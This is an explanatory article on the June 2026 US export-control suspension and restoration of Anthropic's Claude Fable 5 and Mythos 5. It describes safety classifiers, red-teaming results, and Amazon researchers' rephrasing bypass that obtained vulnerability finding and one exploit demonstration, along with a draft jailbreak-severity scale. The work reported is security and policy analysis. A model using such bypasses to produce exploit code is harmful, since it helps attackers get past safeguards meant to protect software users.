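# The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its re-authorization by the US government in June 2026

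## What were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and how did the US government oversee such models?

Claude Fable 5 is an AI model that the American company Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department put Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5, under export controls, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. People have since argued about how serious the flaw in the safeguards was, and whether export law covers a model that customers use over the internet.

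### One model, two products

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models, which people use through a chat app and businesses build into their own software. By early June 2026, investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion, and it had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026).

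Anthropic sorts its larger models into classes by capability. In April 2026 it introduced a class above Opus, previously its highest, with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. It allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

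Anthropic decided against a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to partners including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could find and fix the holes first. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. It also wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop".

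A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted on launch day that the company had gone from a handful of approved users to a public version in less than three months. Anthropic's launch post did not explain what had changed since June 2. Part of the answer may be that the work finished late. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company reassigned staff in the month before launch to double the number of people working on the problem.

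Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives this difference as the reason for the two names. "Fable" comes from the Latin for a tale, and "Mythos" from a related Greek word. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to widen that group in consultation with the US government. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model with its biology safeguards off and its cybersecurity safeguards on.

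Both products cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, but Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* noted that it was twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had sold openly until then. Anthropic planned to give subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge through June 22, then require usage credits until it had the computing capacity to make the model a standard part of their plans.

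The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 made a change across a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The same skill with code made the unguarded model dangerous. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits, with some of the browser's other defenses absent. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged that Mythos 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had a foothold inside them.

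### Jailbreaks, classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for only one task. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of harmful behavior, so the user can work with the model more or less as if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic's main defense against both was the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. For cybersecurity, it worked in two stages. A probe, which is a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened all traffic and passed anything it flagged to a separate language model. The two results together determined whether the system blocked the conversation. Anthropic trained the language model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated tools, with extra weight on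 long tasks in which an AI agent carries out many steps on its own.

The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. A narrower classifier covered work on building frontier language models.

If someone using the Claude app asked Fable 5 to search a program for security holes, the classifier would flag the request, Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the app would tell the user about the switch. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal by default, along with the category of reason for it. They could opt in to the automatic fallback or write their own.

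The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gave an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 did. That conclusion depends on the classifiers, which is why a report of a way around them could matter so much to officials.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. It estimated that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that its staff could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests.

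### What testers found before launch

To test the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It picked tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The main results in the system card were these:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
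|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks, later stretched at times to several steps of a longer attack |
| Public bug bounty, run with the security firm Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked for single tasks |
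| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier attack, and about five on another method | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

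Two more firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their assigned tasks. An outside partner that Anthropic does not name sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them.

These results are good, but weaker than the launch post made them sound, because of limits that Anthropic itself lists. The post cited a bug bounty with over 1,000 hours of testing and no universal jailbreak. Nearly all of that testing took place in the public contest, which targeted Opus 4.8 behind a similar set of classifiers. Contestants also could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker would want to.

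The British result deserves more weight because the institute's staff attacked the actual launch configuration and were making progress. They had not reliably extracted complete long attacks, and were still adapting their method when Fable 5 went on sale. They cautioned that the findings were interim and that the hours spent did not show how Fable 5's safeguards compared with those of other models.

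Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the British institute, private firms and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards in the weeks before launch. The US government's share of those hours is unclear, and the system card has no section on American tests of the safeguards.

On launch day, Anthropic wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to develop that its staff could catch them before anyone used them at scale. In the system card, it estimated that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

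### Federal oversight on June 9

The federal government relied on voluntary cooperation to oversee models like Fable 5. It worked mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI makes agreements with developers that let its staff examine models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had had such agreements since August 2024, and these were later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

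The three companies in that headline joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. CAISI had also tested the safeguards themselves. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government testers attacked early versions of the company's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found a range of vulnerabilities, which Anthropic used to improve the classifiers.

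A second oversight channel had begun a week earlier, on June 2, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate models above a certain threshold "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could let the government use these models for up to 30 days before their planned release "to other trusted partners".

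The 30 days in that clause precede a model's release to trusted partners, such as the members of Project Glasswing. The clause sets no waiting period before a public launch. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, incorrectly describes the order as asking for models 30 days before general release. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of early access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

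The 60 days ran until August 1. When Fable 5 launched, the agencies still had almost eight weeks to set the threshold and design the framework, and Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws already give to a department. A developer could still fairly take the disclaimer as a sign that the government did not intend to decide which models went on sale.

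The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to lead the work on frontier models. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, had only a consulting role, and section 3 does not name CAISI. Yet the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5, using a power unrelated to the order.

That power was export control, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign people. The controls also apply inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

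## What did the order of June 12 require, what led to it, and why did every user lose access?

Twenty-two days passed between the launch of Fable 5 and its return:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected organizations. |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns US officials about Fable 5's safeguards. |
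| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models. |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department. |
| June 26 | The department lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models. |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 for users worldwide. |

Anthropic gave most of these dates in its June 30 post. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the June 26 letter that allowed the partial return of Mythos 5.

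### How Amazon's warning reached the government

After the launch, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and got it to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It had invested $13 billion since 2023 and planned to add up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Amazon did next, based on interviews for Fortune with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Then on Thursday, June 11, Jassy brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger such a model posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same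 day. He described the jailbreak, but he also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

This version, from two people familiar with Amazon, makes the contact look almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) instead described Amazon calling officials on Thursday night to share a report. The government may also have asked first. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had sought Amazon's feedback on the new model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

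Early reports also disagreed on whom Jassy called, and when. The Information, which broke the story, mentioned only senior officials, while the Wall Street Journal named Bessent "and others". Sy and Hudgins, in the PBS interview *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, reported that Jassy spoke to White House officials on Friday. Thursday is better supported, since Axios and Fortune both give it from their own sources. Bessent's role is also fairly well supported. Three weeks later, Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that he was the first official to hear of the problem. Fortune's sequence differs only in including an earlier White House call.

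At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, though people familiar with the discussions told the New York Times that Jassy's message had the most influence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Nothing else on the public record supports so strong a claim, and Anthropic wrote on June 12 that, as far as it knew, the government had received one potential jailbreak.

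The model Amazon had jailbroken was Fable 5, although an administration official said it was Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the first report of the order. Anthropic, which reviewed Amazon's report, named Fable 5 on June 12 and again on June 30. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also named Fable 5 while defending the order. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS that officials were worried about Fable 5 "specifically". The mix-up is understandable, because anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards would reach abilities that officials knew as Mythos. Mythos 5 itself had little to bypass, because its cybersecurity safeguards were already off.

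### The letter

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how Friday, June 12, began. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull its latest model. A person on Anthropic's side said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models over a "national security threat" that the callers did not describe. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, puts the call at 1:15 p.m. Both models were still running when the deadline passed in mid-afternoon.

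In several calls with officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. During one call, Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Amodei to say that the problem had to be solved quickly and that a letter imposing export controls was coming. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m.

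The order, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic until further notice to obtain an "individually-validated license", which officials grant case by case, before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick expressly included deemed exports, so the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as outside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

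It is less clear whether the order covered permanent residents. The New York Times reported that the order shut out green card holders, but the export regulations' definition of "foreign person" normally excludes permanent residents. Anthropic's public statement used the looser phrase "foreign national".

Lutnick's notice was an "is informed" letter, which export officials use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for something. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter went through no interagency review.

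Two news agencies saw copies of the letter and described Lutnick's explanation differently. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Most likely, Lutnick named the kind of danger that the law required him to name but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

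Lutnick explained how to apply for a license, but apparently not what would persuade him to end the restriction. Six days later, four members of the House, two from each party, questioned him in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability, what criteria would lead him to rescind the order, and who in the administration would make that decision.

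### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic switched it off for them too because it had no way to distinguish them from other users.

A company can comply with an ordinary ban on exports to certain countries by blocking internet connections from those places, and Anthropic already barred its products from use within China. The June 12 directive restricted access by citizenship as well, so Anthropic could not serve a Canadian engineer in Seattle. An American in Toronto was arguably a harder case, since the directive also covered every destination outside the United States. To keep serving anyone, Anthropic would have had to establish both the location and citizenship of each user.

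Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address or a US internet connection shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. The problem was worse for business customers, whose own users may never deal with Anthropic. With a few months' notice, the company might have set up identity checks for some of these people, but the order took effect at once, and any mistake risked prosecution.

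The directive also applied inside Anthropic and made no exception for its foreign-born employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at organizations that Anthropic had selected. But Anthropic could not tell from the organization alone what nationality each employee using the model was, so it switched off Mythos 5 for everyone as well.

The cut-off came more than four and a half hours after the letter. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, still had Fable 5 in the Claude app at 9:01 p.m. Eastern Time. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface. The last reply came just before 9:58, and at 9:59 the script received an error message with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the Claude app and the coding tool Claude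 Code kept working without the two newest ones.

Reporters at first described the total shutdown as Anthropic's choice, or as a side effect of a badly fitting rule. A US official later told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after reading the letter and realizing that it effectively meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This account comes from one unnamed official, but it fits the 1 p.m. call, in which the callers asked Anthropic to take both models down for everybody and did not mention foreigners. The Commerce Department could impose export controls within hours, and a condition that Anthropic could not meet had the same result as a ban. Within days, lawyers began disputing whether the law allowed this use of export controls.

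### Why the government acted

Officials have consistently given security as the reason. Kessler made the most direct on-the-record statement at the House hearing in July, when he said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention.

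The government has not published any such evaluation. If Amazon's finding prompted it, officials had roughly a day to do it before sending the letter. Commerce had tested Fable 5 earlier and found no significant concerns, according to people who spoke to the New York Times. Some officials thought Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model had the same capabilities. How dangerous the flaw was depends on what the researchers got Fable 5 to do, but officials clearly disagreed about it.

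Some of the alarm predated Fable 5. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organizations that would receive access to Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, the Washington Post reported. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. The administration then threatened export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the firm's access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The New York Times was told that NSA officials took no part in the June 12 decision, though both reports could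 be true.

Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautioned that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The newspaper's story that the government was already preparing to act makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This claim came from a single unnamed source, who could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

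These reports make it believable that officials were frightened, but they explain tighter control of Mythos better than the recall of Fable 5. The Korean firm had received its access through Project Glasswing, so closing the public product would not have affected that access.

Others in the administration mostly blamed Anthropic's behavior. Sacks wrote on June 13 that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's opening position was "this is not a real issue". One official complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

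Anthropic's side says that the company never refused to fix anything, and that officials gave it a deadline before they gave it any details. Both versions agree that Anthropic argued the finding was minor and left the models up after officials asked for their removal. An official who wanted an immediate shutdown could easily have taken that as a refusal, even if Amodei was offering to discuss a repair.

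The two sides also gave different accounts of the launch. Administration officials said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of June 2, and sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 as the order's first test case. But that order was voluntary, and its procedure had not yet been written. People close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release. A source close to the company had earlier said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody objected. Neither side has published a document that would settle the disagreement.

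The remaining explanation is that the order continued an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government. The Defense Department had wanted a contract to let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed in February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American business. The designation barred the military from using Claude, and defense contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, calling the designation illegal retaliation, according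 to the Miami Herald (2026).

The day after the shutdown, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Sacks had been attacking Anthropic since at least October 2025, when he accused it of using fear to win regulations that suited it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the same administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

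Still, the evidence for retaliation is circumstantial. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, though they could be expected to deny it whether or not it existed. Stronger evidence against retaliation is that relations had been improving. Bessent had worked with Trump's chief of staff to re-engage the company, and White House and intelligence officials were pushing forward a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA. Hegseth's remark shows that he welcomed the order, but there are no reports that he or the Pentagon took part in the decision. The warning that prompted the order came from a company with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success.

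A week after the shutdown, Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" since the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). This is evidence against a vendetta directed from the top, though he was describing how the company acted after it received the letter. By early July, GPT-5.6, a new model from OpenAI, was also on hold while the company held daily technical talks with the government about its release, even though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon may well have made officials quicker to distrust what Amodei told them on June 12, but a security scare and an afternoon of unsuccessful phone calls explain most of what is known.

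## What had Amazon's researchers found, and how dangerous was it?

Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On the public evidence, these results were minor, because weaker models could produce them too. It is much less clear what else a skilled attacker could have done with the same bypass.

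Amazon has apparently not published the report. Most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote for Luta Security, says the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. All the flaws it was supposed to find were therefore already known.

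Moussouris describes the code from the exercise as scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic describes a demonstration of an exploit. They may mean the same thing, since one way to test a patch is to try to trigger the flaw it is supposed to fix.

### The comparison with other models

Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. On June 30, it reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It named eight models that could reproduce the single exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the demonstration cannot have needed anything close to Mythos 5's full ability.

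This is good evidence that the report's results gave attackers little they did not already have. Anyone who wanted that list of flaws could have asked a Chinese model, which the US government cannot switch off. A successful block would also have changed little, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws.

The comparison is much less informative about the bypass itself. It covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic called minor and relatively simple, and an easy test cannot separate a strong model from a weak one. On the harder Firefox test in the system card, Mythos 5 had far outperformed Opus 4.8. To learn how dangerous the bypass was, someone would have to try it on tasks like the Firefox ones and see whether Fable 5's other defenses held. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes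 only what Amazon obtained, and there is no public test of what a determined attacker could have done with it.

Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, while its best product was off the market and it was preparing a stock listing. It gave no prompts or success rates, and outsiders cannot repeat the work without the report.

Still, people with less at stake, including some officials, reached the same view. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quoted. When the controls ended, Johnson wrote in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the capabilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

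Moussouris went further and denied that there had been any bypass, arguing that finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day. That seems too strong, because by her own account Fable 5 refused the researchers' first request and then did much the same work when they asked differently. Even if that work is useful to defenders, the safeguard was meant to stop it and did not.

Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter on June 15 asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence about Amazon's finding than its list of names suggests, because Moussouris wrote that her fellow signers had not read Amazon's report. Its claim about Mythos-class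 models is also hard to reconcile with the Firefox results, or with Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The signers had a stronger case when they said that other models could reproduce the particular tasks in the jailbreak reports.

### The safety margin and the grades of jailbreak

Anthropic called Amazon's finding "a borderline case" for its safeguards. The phrase makes sense only in light of how the company sets its classifiers.

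A classifier has to separate harmless requests from harmful ones, and many cybersecurity requests are hard to place because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. If Anthropic set the classifier to block requests only from the exact point where harm begins, small errors would let harmful requests through. It therefore adds a safety margin by also blocking some harmless requests, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch and accepted that this would frustrate more users.

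When a classifier has a wide safety margin, a prompt can get past it without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak: the user gets answers to requests within the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one harmful behavior, and Anthropic usually rates it low to moderate because an attacker can do so little with it. Anthropic rated all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor, and said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, the most serious grade.

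"Minor" describes the vulnerability finding better than it describes the exploit. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. It classed finding flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk, and Fable 5 blocks much of the low-risk group only as part of the safety margin. Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk and wants to block that group until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate security workers. It also said it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports.

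By Anthropic's list, Amazon's one exploit demonstration looks more like a narrow harmful jailbreak, though a mild one. The list makes an exception for widely available abilities only when the task is finding flaws, not writing exploits, so it would not cover the demonstration even if Anthropic argued that eight other models wrote the same code. Anthropic could also argue that a demonstration for a simple, known flaw doesn't meet its definition of exploit development, but the published descriptions of the code lack the detail to settle that.

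### Scoring the finding on Anthropic's scale

When officials and Anthropic argued on June 12 about whether the jailbreak was serious, they had no agreed way to measure severity. By June 18 they were working on a joint framework for judging future cases, according to a Politico report cited by Herrera and Nolan. On June 30 Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compared the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

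The later draft adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The following ratings apply the criteria to Amazon's finding. They are rough inferences from the public accounts, not official ratings.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What the public record supports | What it leaves open |
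|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | Zero or close to it, since other models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | What the bypass would have yielded on harder targets |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and types of attack | Above zero, since it worked on more than one flaw, but with exploit code in only one case | Whether it worked for other offensive tasks |
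| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI models to turn the technique into an attack | Mixed: the prompting was simple, but Moussouris describes several manual steps after it | How much time and skill those steps took |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, since it was simple and Anthropic described it in outline on June 12 | Who else had found it before then |

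Under the draft rules, a finding that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0 without being scored on the other three measures.

During the calls on June 12, Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and gave this as a reason not to worry. On Anthropic's own later scale, however, simplicity makes a jailbreak worse because it raises the scores for weaponization and discoverability. The case for calling Amazon's finding harmless therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that attackers gained nothing new, and the main evidence for that claim is Anthropic's comparison.

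Anthropic measures the gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible measure for deciding whether to withdraw a model, since withdrawing it doesn't remove capabilities that attackers can get elsewhere. But it also means that a jailbreak can be rated less severe just because competing models have improved, even though the safeguard failed in the same way.

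Anthropic also wrote the scale after the Amazon case, when it could see how the case would be rated. The scale limits leniency by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. One listed reason for raising it is that no fix is likely soon. Moussouris believed this applied to Amazon's finding, and wrote that any attempt to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders. But by the end of June, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

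Anthropic was still describing the framework as an early draft in late November 2026, and there is no public sign that the government or another AI developer has adopted it. Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

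### The government's case

Officials were less concerned with the particular flaws in Amazon's report than with the model behind the safeguards. David Sacks argued in a post, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that Amazon had broken the guardrails separating a consumer product from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He wrote that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly deny that a bypass to it was serious. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the government's position was that the classifiers did not sufficiently separate Fable 5 from Mythos.

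This also explains why officials were not persuaded that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other available models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. On that view, bypassing Fable 5's safeguards was more dangerous than bypassing GPT-5.5's because it might give users access to Mythos 5, a more capable model than GPT-5.5.

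There is a reasonable case for acting before anyone has settled how severe a jailbreak is. The first testers' results show only the minimum that a model can be made to do, and Amazon's testers got theirs within two days of launch. British government testers were also making progress when Fable 5 went on sale. If a worse bypass existed, attackers could have collected working exploits before Anthropic noticed. Nobody could have taken those exploits back, whereas the government could lift the suspension, as it later did. Anthropic's own doubts about safeguards a week before launch also gave officials some reason to treat an early failure as a warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated".

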